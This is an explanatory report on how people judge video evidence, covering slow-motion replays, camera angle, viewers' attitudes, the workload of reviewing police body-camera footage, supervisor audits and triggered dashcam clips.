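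More recently, Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, had 177 people estimate the speed and duration of everyday actions, such as pouring tea, in slowed, normal and accelerated clips. Both estimates were inaccurate, and they were not related by simple arithmetic. The study did not measure judgments of intent.

Adaptation is another possible cause. After people watch slow motion for a while, it starts to look normal, so an action seems to happen at normal speed but take longer. In experiments by Mather's research group at the University of Lincoln, this took about 30 seconds of viewing. The group therefore advises against playing slowed clips repeatedly, as a lawyer might in court.

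### What referees decide

Two studies of elite football officials produced conflicting results on the effect of slow motion. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked referees to choose a sanction for each of 60 tackles. Mather and Breivik asked officials about both the sanction and whether the contact was deliberate.

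| | Spitz and colleagues | Mather and Breivik |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 referees from five European countries | 80 referees and assistants from the top two English divisions |
| Slow-motion speed | Quarter speed | Quarter speed |
| Content of the slow clip | Same action as the normal clip | Shorter stretch around the contact |
| Effect of slow motion | Harsher sanctions | No overall change in judged intent |
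| Agreement with expert panel, normal speed | 61% | 55.0% |
| Agreement with expert panel, slow motion | 63% | 55.4% |

In the study by Spitz and colleagues, slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.5. In Mather and Breivik's study, officials called the contact deliberate 56% of the time at normal speed and 54% in slow motion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But slow motion sharpened the officials' distinctions between offences, making incidents for which the original referee had shown a yellow card (a caution) look less severe and those that had earned a red card (a sending-off) look more severe.

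Both groups were elite officials, so expertise cannot explain the disagreement, but the clips might. Mather and Breivik's clips all lasted six seconds, so a slow-motion clip covered only a second and a half of play, while a normal-speed clip also showed the build-up and aftermath. The clips therefore differed in how much action they showed as well as in speed. This resembles real video review but makes the study a weaker test of speed alone.

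The International Football Association Board, which writes the laws of the game, told video referees to use slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge an offence's intensity. Spitz and colleagues also recommend normal speed for judging intent, but Mather and Breivik think the restriction on slow motion could be relaxed.

### Harsher decisions that are no less accurate

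Referees can become harsher without becoming less accurate, as they did in the first study. Suppose slow motion leads a referee to change six yellow cards to red, and three of those tackles deserved a red. He has corrected three mistakes and made three new ones, so his score stays the same. In signal detection terms, his criterion has shifted without any change in his sensitivity.

"Accurate" here means only that a referee agreed with a panel of experts. Spitz and colleagues' panel could watch the videos at both speeds and knew what the original referee had decided. The low rates of agreement suggest that the rules also leave room for interpretation. Neither study could check what the players intended, and Hüttner and colleagues note the same limitation for their basketball fouls. Viewers might therefore overestimate intent in slow motion, underestimate it at normal speed, or both.

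Slow motion is more clearly useful for judging what physically happened. In an earlier experiment by Spitz's group, referees who watched in slow motion were better at deciding whether there had been a foul, but no better at choosing the right card. The improvement was greatest at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be pushing each other at once. In another study, assistant referees judged offside more accurately at slower speeds. Offside depends on where the players are when a teammate passes the ball, and slow motion makes that moment easier to see.

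In the basketball experiment, participants identified more of the fouls at half speed than at normal speed, and quarter speed brought no reliable further gain. Their ratings of intent rose reliably only at quarter speed. This suggests that half speed may be better for finding fouls, but four clips are too few to establish a safe playback speed, and participants saw the same fouls several times.

### Body cameras and dashboard cameras

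A camera's position can also change how intentional an action looks, because it determines how much of the actor viewers can see. A police body camera faces away from the officer and shows little of them, while a dashboard camera may show the officer's whole body. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in eight experiments with silent footage.

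In the first experiment, 250 people watched videos of two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window. On a seven-point scale, they rated the officers' actions as less intentional in body-camera footage (5.10) than in dashboard footage (5.61). They also blamed the officers less and recommended less punishment. In two other experiments, actors bumped into each other while both types of camera filmed them, and the difference in perceived intent appeared again. Across all eight experiments, the average correlation between camera type and perceived intent was 0.30, a moderate effect.

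Instructing people to imagine the officer's thoughts did not change the difference between the cameras, and neither did telling them that an innocent person had been hurt. These results do not support the explanation that body-camera viewers are lenient because they take the officer's perspective and want to avoid blame.

Turner and colleagues found more support for visual salience, the idea that viewers attribute more intent to a person who stands out on screen. They filmed simple deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. The average intent rating was 4.97 when the body camera showed none of the wearer's body. It rose to 6.46 when the wearer's arms or feet were visible, about the same as for dashboard footage (6.40). This comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers filmed the versions separately and moved the camera from the chest to the shoulder to show the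 arms or feet. In a later experiment, they added the wearer's name and photograph to the footage that hid the body, to remind viewers who was acting, but this did not raise the ratings.

Unusually for this research, these clips have a right answer, because the actors plainly did these things on purpose. So the viewers who could not see the wearer's body were the ones who misjudged the acts, by seeing too little intent. For the real police incidents, nobody can say which camera gave the more accurate impression. Turner and colleagues accept that dashboard footage may exaggerate intent, just as body-camera footage may hide it.

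### Filmed confessions

The psychologist Daniel Lassiter studied a similar effect in recorded police interrogations. Viewers tend to judge a confession as more voluntary when the camera shows only the suspect than when it also shows the interrogator. They are judging whether the suspect spoke freely, not whether he intended a crime, but the explanation is much the same. The suspect dominates the picture, so viewers see him as the source of what he says and can more easily overlook pressure from someone off screen.

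Turner and colleagues, citing a 2002 paper by Lassiter's group, say such effects arise mainly when people perceive a scene, not when they later remember it. If so, a warning given after the recording ends may come too late to help much, and filming both people would be a better remedy.

### From perceived intent to a decision

For their last experiment, Turner and colleagues recruited 203 people in Chicago who were eligible for jury duty. The participants read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic. The startled driver accelerated and crashed. Some participants also watched a 70-second video of the incident. The participants then decided, as a grand jury would, whether to indict the officer (send the case to trial).

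| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent (out of 7) | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Would indict for battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |

The body camera again made the officer's actions look less intentional than the dashboard camera did, and participants who saw its footage were less willing to indict. People who only read the report saw the least intent but were the most willing to indict. Turner and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that these readers may have imagined something different from what the video showed.

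Perceived intent only weakly predicted whether a participant would indict. Changing how deliberate an act looks may therefore have little effect on the decision, or something else in the video may outweigh it. The participants also decided alone. A real grand jury has 16 to 23 members, who discuss the case and usually indict when prosecutors ask them to.

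## How attitudes shape what viewers see in the same video

People can disagree about what a video shows even when they watch it at the same speed and from the same camera. In March 2001, police near Atlanta clocked Victor Harris at 73 miles an hour where the limit was 55. He fled, and they chased him for about seven minutes. Timothy Scott, an officer who had joined the chase without knowing why it began, then rammed Harris's car from behind. The crash paralysed Harris from the neck down. He sued Scott for using unreasonable force, and the key evidence was video from inside the police cars.

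In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled that Scott should win without a trial, because they thought the video discredited Harris's account of the chase and no reasonable jury could find for him. Justice Stevens thought the same video confirmed the lower courts' view of the facts, which had favoured Harris. The majority put the video online and wrote that they were "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself". SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Breyer advised readers to watch it because it had made a difference to his view of the case. Wasserman (2008), in *Video Evidence and Summary Judgment*, objected that the Court had accepted the myth that video needs no interpretation, and had disregarded witnesses who contradicted the video.

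### Showing the chase to 1,350 people

*Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (Kahan, Hoffman and Braman, 2009) tested the majority's claim by showing the chase to about 1,350 American adults from an online panel. Participants first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including Harris's injuries. They then watched about six minutes of footage as if they were jurors and answered five questions: how much danger Harris posed to the public, how much he posed to the police, whether the chase was worth the risk, who was more at fault, and whether the danger justified ramming him.

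Most participants agreed with the Court. About 75% thought the danger justified the ramming, and 74% blamed Harris more than the police. They were more divided about the chase itself, with 45% saying it was not worth the danger and the police should have tried to arrest Harris later. Even on the ramming, two viewers picked at random would disagree about 38% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25).

People who disagreed with the Court tended to share certain traits. Each row of the table shows the gap between two groups' average answers on a scale from 1 to 6. The group listed first was less favourable to the police.

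| Statement | Black and white viewers | Democrats and Republicans | Egalitarians and hierarchs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| The chase was not worth the danger | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| The danger justified the ramming | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Hierarchs prefer a society with clear ranks and roles, while egalitarians reject such distinctions. The researchers measured these outlooks weeks before showing viewers the chase, so watching it cannot have influenced the measurements.

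Most of these gaps are modest. Even among Black viewers, the average answer on the ramming was 3.51, almost at the midpoint, and the other groups in the table leaned towards the police. Together, all the characteristics the researchers recorded explained only about 4% to 14% of the variation in answers. Differences became large when several characteristics coincided. The researchers' statistical model predicted that 87% of wealthy, very conservative white men from the West would think the ramming justified, compared with about 35% of liberal Black women on modest incomes in the Northeast. These are predictions for people with strong views, not counts of actual viewers.

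Political and cultural groups disagreed more about whether the police had responded properly than about how dangerous Harris's driving was. Viewers over 53 rated the danger to the public about the same as viewers under 37 did, contrary to Stevens's suggestion that older people, who learned to drive on dark two-lane roads, would see less danger in the chase. But the older viewers were more inclined to say that the chase was not worth it. The age groups, too, seem to have disagreed more about how the police should respond to a dangerous driver than about what Harris did.

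### One protest with two descriptions

The chase study compared people who already differed in many ways. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that also varied what viewers believed about the footage. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police, who had broken up their demonstration. The police claimed the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately for their cause.

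All the participants watched the same demonstration. Half believed it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed it was a protest outside a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from serving.

People with opposing outlooks who had heard the same description of the protest disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did people who shared an outlook but had heard different descriptions. In general, viewers saw more misconduct when the protesters' supposed cause offended their values.

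This reversal rules out some simpler explanations. If egalitarians were just more tolerant of protest, they would have been more lenient in both versions. If people assumed that protesters outside clinics were more likely to block doors, the clinic description would have shifted everyone's answers in the same direction.

Neither description was true. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, Kahan explains that his team could not find stock footage that would pass for both protests, so they used scenes from a visit to Cambridge, Massachusetts, by the Westboro Baptist Church, an anti-gay group that attracts large counter-demonstrations. In a preliminary test, judges and lawyers believed whichever description they heard, so legal training did not help them notice that it was false.

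The experiment was modelled on a 1950s study in which students from two rival colleges watched film of a football game between their teams. Kahan and his co-authors write that students at both colleges were much more likely to think the referee was wrong when he penalised their own side.

A description can also affect what viewers notice when they have no side to take. In the test with the pirate and the parcel, viewers noticed the woman far more often if they had been told to look for her. A reviewer who reads someone else's account before watching a recording may notice what it mentions and miss the rest.

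### Where viewers look

Attitudes might affect judgments by changing where people look. The psychologists Yael Granot and Emily Balcetis tested this in a study that Granot said was inspired by the car-chase study, according to Yale Daily News' *Video evidence not immune from bias* (2014). In two of the experiments, participants answered questions about how strongly they identified with the police officer in the video, then watched an altercation between police and civilians while the researchers tracked their eyes. In general, the more strongly viewers identified with one person in the altercation, the more harshly they punished the other.

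In preliminary work by Balcetis, described in the research grant database Grantome, the way people watched video evidence made them more punitive towards members of other groups than towards their own. Granot and Balcetis (2014) concluded that the way people watch a video can make biased decisions worse.

Eye tracking records where viewers look during the video, before they have to justify a verdict. This makes it harder to argue that attitudes affect only what people say afterwards. But a viewer can look straight at an event without noticing it, and two viewers who look at the same hand may disagree about whether it is pushing or pointing.

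It is also unclear what causes what. Someone who distrusts the police may watch the officer closely because she expects trouble, and the same distrust could make her punish him more, whatever she sees. *Eyes on Crime* (Qu-Lee, Granot and colleagues, 2019) examined such possibilities with 152 people, including whether viewers' gaze depends on how predictable or malevolent they think the police are.

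In the second of the 2014 experiments, Granot's team randomly assigned participants where to focus. This is a better way to test whether looking affects judgment, because existing attitudes should be about equal across the groups. However, participants told to watch one person may also infer that his behaviour is what matters.

### Seeing, judging and answering

Viewers with different attitudes may notice or remember different things. They may agree about what happened but hold people to different standards. They may also know what they saw and still give the answer that helps their side.

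Researchers can isolate standards by describing an action in words, so that nobody has to work out what happened. Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025), in *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, did this with a list of 25 controversial protest actions, such as blocking a road. In three experiments with 2,776 people, participants said which actions were acceptable for protesters with a particular cause. The researchers modelled the chance of a "yes" as

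Pr(yes) = logit⁻¹[α(θ + β)]

Here θ is how tolerant the participant is, β is how acceptable the action is, and α is how sharply the action separates tolerant participants from strict ones. The function logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%. A participant has a double standard if θ changes when only the protesters or their cause changes. For example, if agreeing with the cause raises a participant's θ from 0 to 0.5, her chance of accepting a borderline action (α = 1, β = 0) rises from 50% to 62%.

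Progressive participants found more of the same actions acceptable when they agreed with the cause. Conservatives were somewhat more accepting of protests for restricting abortion than of protests against restricting it, but found protests for and against defunding the police equally unacceptable. Reimer and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people favoured protesters of their own class, race or gender, so in these experiments agreement with the cause mattered more than belonging to the same group.

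The results show that people who agree on the facts can still apply different standards. They don't show that this explains the disagreement over the protest video, where participants also differed on more concrete matters, such as whether protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces. Those participants could have perceived the scene differently or slanted their answers to help the side they preferred.

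To show that perception differs, researchers need questions that the footage can settle. At the Supreme Court hearing, Breyer described watching Harris swerve around oncoming cars and go through a red light, and Harris's lawyer replied, "I didn't see that." Anyone can check the video for a red light, but none of the five questions in the 2009 study was about one. With checkable questions, researchers could pay viewers for correct answers, which would help separate mistaken perception from partisan answering because viewers who knew the truth would have a reason to report it.

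How to resolve a disagreement also depends on its cause. Replaying the scene may change the mind of a viewer who missed the red light, but it is unlikely to sway one who saw it and still thinks the police should have let Harris go.

### Whether clearer footage brings agreement

The protest experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose footage that fitted two different stories. Most people might agree about a clearer recording, whatever their attitudes. The chase video gives this some support, since viewers from most backgrounds thought Harris had been dangerous. But the two studies asked different questions about different events, so comparing them cannot show how much ambiguity matters. A better test would show similar groups a clear and an unclear recording of the same event.

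Police forces often hope that body cameras will settle disputes about officers' conduct. Testing whether video reduces disagreement requires comparing viewers with people who only hear or read about the incident. The chase study had no such comparison group, but the mock grand-jury experiment by Turner and colleagues did, and disagreement was no lower among people who saw video. Two randomly chosen people who had only read the police report would disagree 39% of the time about whether to indict the officer for assault. The figure was 41% among those who also watched the dashboard-camera video and 50%, the highest possible for a yes-or-no decision, among those who also watched the body-camera video.

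This was a single incident, and the percentages do not show whether the judgments of people who trust the police moved closer to those of people who don't. Agreement would also be a poor measure of accuracy, because footage that does not show the officer's body could mislead everyone in the same way.

### Possible remedies

The protest experiment suggests that giving viewers fixed criteria is not enough to make them agree. Participants had to decide whether the protesters' behaviour counted as threatening, intimidating or blocking under a particular law, and they still divided according to their values. The criteria may have reduced the disagreement, but no group judged the video without them, so the experiment did not test this. Narrower questions may work better. In the chase study, political and cultural groups disagreed less about how dangerous Harris had been than about whether the police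 had acted properly.

Another option is to withhold the context from reviewers. Viewers who don't know what a protest is about cannot favour its cause. But every participant in the protest experiment heard one of the two descriptions, so the results don't show how much viewers would disagree if they heard neither. Reviewers may also need the context to judge an action. For example, they cannot tell whether someone was allowed through a door unless they know who that person is.

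Granot and Balcetis suggest directing viewers' attention. They reason that if where people look can promote bias, guiding their gaze might also reduce it. Warnings about bias may help less because, as Kahan and colleagues point out, people are good at recognising this kind of bias in others but not in themselves.

Having several people rate a clip independently works best when their errors are unrelated. Majority votes improved face searches in railway footage, where viewers had no side to take. But if raters share an attitude, voting can strengthen its influence. Based on the model in the chase study, a majority vote of three people like the wealthy conservatives would find the ramming justified about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for one of them alone. For three people like the liberal women, the figure would drop from 35% to 28%, so voting would widen the gap between the two groups.

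A panel with mixed views would split more often than a like-minded one. A split vote shows that the footage is open to dispute, even though it does not show who is right. A single reviewer's report would not reveal that dispute.

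## Workload records from body-worn camera evidence

Participants in the jury experiments watched a few minutes of footage that researchers had chosen. In a real criminal case, lawyers first have to go through whatever the police recorded. This has become a large part of the job in the United States, where most police officers now wear body cameras. Budget requests, staffing studies and audits give some idea of how many hours of footage there are and how much of it people watch.

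### Why lawyers have to watch it

American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that could help the accused, a duty known as the Brady rule after a 1963 Supreme Court case. Many states require little more than this constitutional minimum, while others have "open-file" systems that give the defence much wider access (Basilio, 2024, *A Long Way from Brady*). Under either system, a prosecutor can't tell whether a recording helps the accused until someone has watched it.

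In 2018, Virginia's legislature ordered a study of this work, the Virginia Compensation Board's *Workgroup Study of the Impact of Body Worn Cameras on Workload* (2018). The working group included prosecutors and the local governments that might have to pay for more prosecutors. Its members asked whether cheaper staff could watch the footage. A judge and the state bar's ethics counsel advised that a prosecutor has to examine all the footage in a case, because it might clear the defendant, reduce the sentence or discredit a witness. Other employees could log the recordings and edit out private details.

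Defence lawyers also have to investigate. Wisconsin's public defender agency, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, holds that an attorney must watch all the video in a case and go through it with the client. This position appears in the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Video Evidence Server Storage and Workload Staffing (Public Defender)* (2021), a budget paper for state legislators.

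The footage is often several times longer than the incident. A police commander in Durango, Colorado, told The Journal that a 45-minute drink-driving stop can produce four hours of video, because each backup officer and each car has a camera (*Mammoth amount of police bodycam footage becoming a headache for prosecutors*). Most of this footage shows the same events, but a lawyer cannot safely skip the duplicates, since one microphone may have picked up a remark that the others did not.

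*The Evidentiary Value of Body-Worn Camera Footage* (2019) surveyed prosecutors and public defenders in three counties in New York, California and Texas. Both groups agreed that footage helped them prepare cases but took extra time to view and assess.

### How much video a case contains

The public defender's office in Milwaukee counted the video it received between December 2019 and August 2020:

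| | Misdemeanours | Felonies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with video | 448 | 597 | 1,045 |
| Videos | 4,247 | 8,722 | 12,969 |
| Hours | 1,391 | 2,611 | 4,002 |
| Hours per case | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The average recording lasted about 18.5 minutes. The 3.8-hour average excludes cases without video, so the average across all the office's cases was lower.

The agency extrapolated from these numbers to the whole state. It estimated that a trial lawyer may need to review more than 529 hours of video a year, about a quarter of a 2,080-hour working year, and that downloading and reviewing the footage would take the equivalent of 90.8 full-time posts. The budget paper does not show the calculation.

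The two figures are probably one estimate expressed in two ways. Multiplying 90.8 posts by 2,080 hours gives about 189,000 hours, or 529 hours each for 357 lawyers, which is close to the agency's 372 assistant public defenders. The estimate of 529 hours per lawyer is lower than the caseload rules would suggest. Wisconsin law sets a year's work for one lawyer at 184.5 felonies or 492 misdemeanours, and at the Milwaukee averages these would include 806 or 1,530 hours of video. The agency may have allowed for cases without video. Its staff took on 73,554 trial cases in 2019–20, and 189,000 hours would be about right if two-thirds of them had as much video as the average Milwaukee case and the rest had none.

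So the estimate is plausible, but it came from an agency that was asking for money to fund 40 new posts. The budget bill offered ten. The Milwaukee figures also measure the length of the recordings, not the time that lawyers spent on them. A lawyer can spend less time than that by playing duplicate angles at high speed, or more by replaying an arrest and then watching it again with her client.

### How many cameras one prosecutor can cover

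Virginia's working group tried to base a staffing rule on footage. It used surveys answered by 114 of the state's 120 chief local prosecutors. Police in 84 of their areas had introduced cameras or were doing so, with 7,486 cameras in total. Only 21 of those 84 prosecutors' offices had received extra staff to handle the footage. Fifty-one offices reported a combined 181,192 hours of footage a year, although many of their figures were estimates.

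Prosecutors proposed one additional lawyer for every 50 cameras. The ratio came from Virginia Beach, where the chief prosecutor calculated from 2014 arrests that cameras on every officer would have given his office more than 14,000 hours of footage. Watching all of it would take about seven people a year, at 2,000 working hours each.

Prosecutors elsewhere most often cited a ratio of one post for every 100 cameras. A member of the working group traced it to the city prosecutor's office in Phoenix, Arizona, which handles only misdemeanours and had calculated the ratio for its own use. By then, Phoenix was considering a ratio closer to one post for every 75 cameras. The Virginia group also chose one for every 75, as a minimum for places where the prosecutor and the local government could not agree on a number, and acknowledged that it had too little data to set a permanent standard.

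Figures from Hanover County, Virginia, offer a rough check. The sheriff's office expected 150 cameras to produce 5,371 hours of footage a year, or about 36 hours per camera. A prosecutor who spent a 2,000-hour working year only watching video at normal speed could keep up with about 56 cameras. With 75 cameras, she would receive about 2,700 hours of footage a year, and with 100 cameras about 3,600. One prosecutor for every 75 or 100 cameras is therefore enough only if existing staff do some of the viewing, or if lawyers speed up the footage or leave some of it unwatched.

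Prosecutors may also have to redact a video before disclosing it or showing it in court. Blurring faces or removing medical details and addresses takes between one and a half and four times the length of the recording. Consultants in Baltimore County, Maryland, counted 6,701 hours of footage from incidents that became prosecutors' cases in the first half of 2018. Seven full-time employees could have watched all of it once, but the prosecutor's office already had 11 positions for camera work, and the consultants calculated that it needed six more unless it found a faster way to redact.

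### Colorado's figures for 2025

In January 2026, Colorado Public Radio reported that the district attorney's office in Jefferson County handled 24,000 hours of video in 2022 and 41,000 in 2025, a rise of about 70%. A mid-grade felony case, such as an aggravated burglary, used to involve three or four recordings and now involves 50 or 60. A routine vehicular homicide case can involve up to 90 hours of body-camera and dashboard footage.

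Jefferson County district attorney Alexis King told colleagues that her felony lawyers have about 100 cases each, with at least four to six hours of body-camera video per case. According to her presentation, each lawyer is therefore responsible for reviewing 400 hours within 21 days of a case being filed. The deadline applies to each case separately, so a lawyer would have to fit all 400 hours into the roughly 120 working hours in that period only if the 100 cases were filed on the same day. If a lawyer handles 100 cases a year, the video would take up 20% to 30% of their working time, which is close to the Wisconsin estimate. The share would be higher if a lawyer has 100 cases open at once and new ones keep replacing them.

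More video can increase the workload even when the number of criminal cases falls. Sean Murray, the district attorney for the area around Durango, told The Journal that his district has fewer criminal cases than a couple of decades ago, but that lawyers spend much more time on each one. A state task force concluded that the volume of digital evidence could threaten the "functioning of a fair justice system".

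### What gives way when there is too little time

Footage can delay a case before lawyers even receive it. In Austin, Texas, police had a backlog of footage to deliver in about 4,500 of the district attorney's cases and 3,900 of the county attorney's, according to Citizen Portal's *Austin officials pressed over backlog of body‑worn camera footage for prosecutions* (2026). The chief public defender said her lawyers waited six to nine months for footage. These figures are unconfirmed, since they come from an AI-generated summary of a public meeting and no official document or established news outlet seems to have published them. Austin had earlier trouble sharing footage. KTBB's *Austin PD says it ‘restricts’ some evidence from DA, defense* (2024) quoted a statement in which the police and the district attorney blamed "complications" on changes to their technology and procedures.

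Dallas police lost track of recordings because nobody had tagged them. According to NCJA's *Dallas police bungle digital records storage raising concerns*, officers found more than 89,000 untagged files, mostly videos, through an internal audit and had since reduced the number to 52,000. An untagged file stays on the server but is very hard to find, so prosecutors may never learn that they should disclose it.

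Viewing time can add to the delay. The district attorney of Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, named viewing time as one cause of his backlog of felony cases, along with staff shortages and a new computer system (Texas Public Radio, 2024). By late 2026 the backlog had fallen from 6,330 cases to 2,805, after 76 prosecutors worked more than 12,600 hours of overtime, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gonzales leaves Bexar County DA's office with smaller backlog, lingering challenges* (2026). The prosecutors used the overtime to review whole cases, so these numbers don't measure how much of the delay was due to video.

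A prosecutor could save time by waiting to watch footage until she knows whether the defendant will plead guilty. The Virginia working group considered this and saw three problems. Defence lawyers often announce a plea only shortly before trial. They should not advise a plea until they have reviewed the evidence themselves, so they need the footage first. And if an unwatched recording is later found to contain evidence that would have helped the defendant, the conviction may be open to challenge on appeal. These points concern what lawyers should do and do not show how often people plead guilty before either side has watched the video, which would be one of the most serious consequences of a backlog.

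Prosecutors also watch selectively, whatever their duty requires. The Virginia group heard that understaffed offices prioritize serious offences, footage of victims and witnesses, and cases that are close to trial or in which the defence has asked for the video. Prosecutors in Henrico County have no direct access to the police department's recordings, so they request them for particular cases. Over three years they requested an average of 2,006 hours a year for 2,191 cases, or 55 minutes a case, about a quarter of the Milwaukee average. The comparison is rough because the two offices handle different cases, but it suggests that a lawyer's workload depends heavily on how much footage she requests.

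Ranking cases by seriousness makes sense when a long prison sentence is at stake, but a recording with the best evidence for someone facing a minor charge may never be reviewed. Searching footage with a specific question also saves time, but the reviewer can miss a helpful moment that neither the client nor the police report mentions.

Another option is to have someone else watch the video first. Wisconsin's public defender agency requested 40 posts, 33 of them for paralegals, secretaries, investigators and other staff who are not lawyers. These staff would obtain and organise the video and do a preliminary review, while lawyers kept the ethical duty to review it. A lawyer who rewatches everything saves time on downloading and filing but little on viewing. To save more, she has to rely on the staff's notes for some of the footage, and she will probably miss anything they overlooked there.

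### Transcripts and AI search

People can read a conversation much faster than they can listen to it, and they can search a transcript for a name or phrase. But a transcript doesn't capture silent events, such as a hand moving towards a pocket. Murray also noted that a camera saves video but no audio from the 30 seconds before an officer switches it on. A transcript therefore omits the moments that may explain why the officer started recording.

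Several products now do more than transcribe footage. Truleo, a Chicago company, sells police departments software that analyses what officers say on camera and flags behaviour for supervisors. Its co-founder Anthony Tassone claimed in MPR News' *Most police body camera footage goes unseen; AI is changing that* (2023) that most departments review less than 1% of their videos. He was promoting a product meant to address this problem, and the figure is not a published measurement.

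Police in Paterson, New Jersey, wrote in a planning document that Truleo's software would let them "review 100% of body worn camera footage", ProPublica reported. That figure is the share of footage reviewed, not the share of incidents found, and no independent test of the software's detection rate seems to be public. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, an outside evaluation of Truleo, examined the product's risks to civil liberties and the company's safeguards, and recommended independent testing of the benefits Truleo claims.

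Some academics also use large language models to study police behaviour across many videos, according to Connecticut Public's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). These academics can tolerate more mistakes than a lawyer can. If software mishears one sentence in a hundred at random, their averages will barely change, but a defendant may lose the one sentence that supports her account.

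Unequal access to such tools could also put one side at a disadvantage. James Karbach of Colorado's public defender service told Colorado Public Radio that others might prepare in two hours what takes his colleagues 40 hours, though he meant these figures as an illustration. *Senate Bill 25-240* requires Colorado's task force to study the gap, including download times and who can use electronic search and automated transcripts.

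### How much police supervisors watch

Most recordings never become evidence. In Baltimore County, about a third of the hours the consultants examined came from incidents that prosecutors took on. Police supervisors are still supposed to look at some of the footage to check how officers behave and whether they use their cameras properly.

Reviewers see very little of the footage from body-worn cameras. Los Angeles officers record about 8,000 interactions with the public on an average day, and the department says it does not have the staff to monitor them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). If each interaction produced one recording of average length for Milwaukee, about 300 people would have to watch for eight hours a day to keep up.

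The Austin Monitor's *City audit says Austin police could be better about keeping track* (2019) reported that city auditors checked 151 videos from a six-month period in 2018 and 2019 and found that a supervisor had watched one of them. Because the sample was small, supervisors might have watched up to about 4% of all recordings, if the auditors chose the videos at random. Patrol supervisors had told the department's leaders that their quarterly reviews were "redundant".

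The Chicago Police Department required its watch operations lieutenants, who supervise patrols, to review just one randomly selected recording a day. In 2019, the Chicago Office of Inspector General reported in *OIG Public Safety Section Finds the Chicago Police Department Has Not Complied* that lieutenants in seven districts had not completed all their reviews over a five-month period. The department also had no standard procedure for the reviews, and it still lacked one when the inspector general checked again for *OIG Follow-Up Finds That the Chicago Police Department Has Partially Implemented*.

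Random selection keeps supervisors from choosing only their favourite officers or the easiest clips. But most of what they watch will be routine, and they can only sample recordings that exist. An officer who switches off his camera before stealing something leaves no video of the theft. The Los Angeles department suspected members of one gang unit of doing this. Finding such gaps requires comparing the recordings with dispatch logs or arrest reports. Chicago had no policy for identifying incidents that officers should have filmed but did not.

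None of these audits measured how many problems supervisors overlook in the videos they do watch. An audit in Charlotte, North Carolina, came closest. Supervisors there watch randomly chosen videos from every officer each month and note a concern about 3% of the time. According to WCNC Charlotte, auditors questioned the work of 24 supervisors who had watched 2,200 videos between them without documenting any concerns. At the usual rate, they would have noted about 66.

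Chance may explain these 24 blank records, because the auditors singled out the supervisors for having recorded nothing. Each supervisor watched about 92 videos, and one who notes concerns at the usual rate has about a 6% chance of noting none in that many. Among 400 such supervisors, about 24 would have a blank record by chance, so the result is suspicious only if Charlotte had far fewer than 400 supervisors doing these reviews. Even then, the 24 may have had better officers, or may have dealt with small problems in conversation without writing them down.

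The 3% counts the concerns that supervisors recorded rather than the problems in the footage, so it is not a reliable benchmark either. Auditors could learn more by having a second person watch a sample of the same videos without knowing what the supervisor wrote. The supervisor may have missed any problem that only the second viewer reported, though both might overlook the same thing.

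## Fleet dashcam programmes that review only triggered clips

A supervisor who picks recordings at random will spend most of her time watching routine work. Some trucking companies instead use event-triggered review, in which a sensor or program flags short clips and people watch only those. A manager may see 12 seconds of a driver's ten hours on the road, or none of it.

### From a hard brake to a talk with the driver

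FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) describes one such programme in detail. FMCSA, the US regulator of commercial trucks and buses, paid Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech to test a camera system sold by DriveCam.

The camera sits behind the rear-view mirror and films both the road and the driver's face. It records continuously so that it can capture the seconds before an event, but it saves only the footage around a trigger. In the trial, the trigger was an acceleration of about half that of gravity (0.5 g). A vehicle braking that hard from 60 miles an hour would stop in about five and a half seconds. When triggered, the device saved the eight seconds before the trigger and the four seconds after it, and sent the clip to DriveCam over the mobile network.

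DriveCam's analysts, who had five weeks' training, watched the clips and discarded any triggered by a pothole or bumpy road. For the rest, they recorded the likely cause and any risky behaviour, such as using a phone or following too closely. Software turned these entries into a score of up to 11. An unbelted driver scored 3, and a near-crash with an unbelted driver on the phone scored 11. Clips scoring 5 or more normally went to the driver's manager, who was supposed to watch the clip with the driver, identify the cause and discuss how to avoid a repeat.

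Other systems may trigger when the vehicle swerves, or when a vision model recognises something in the video, such as a phone in the driver's hand.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Trigger recall is the share of real events that the trigger flags. Trigger precision is the share of flags that are real events. Suppose a fleet has 100 dangerous events in a month (all the numbers in this table are invented):

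| Threshold | Dangerous events flagged | Harmless events flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 95 | 1,900 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 g | 70 | 280 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.7 g | 35 | 15 | 35% | 70% |

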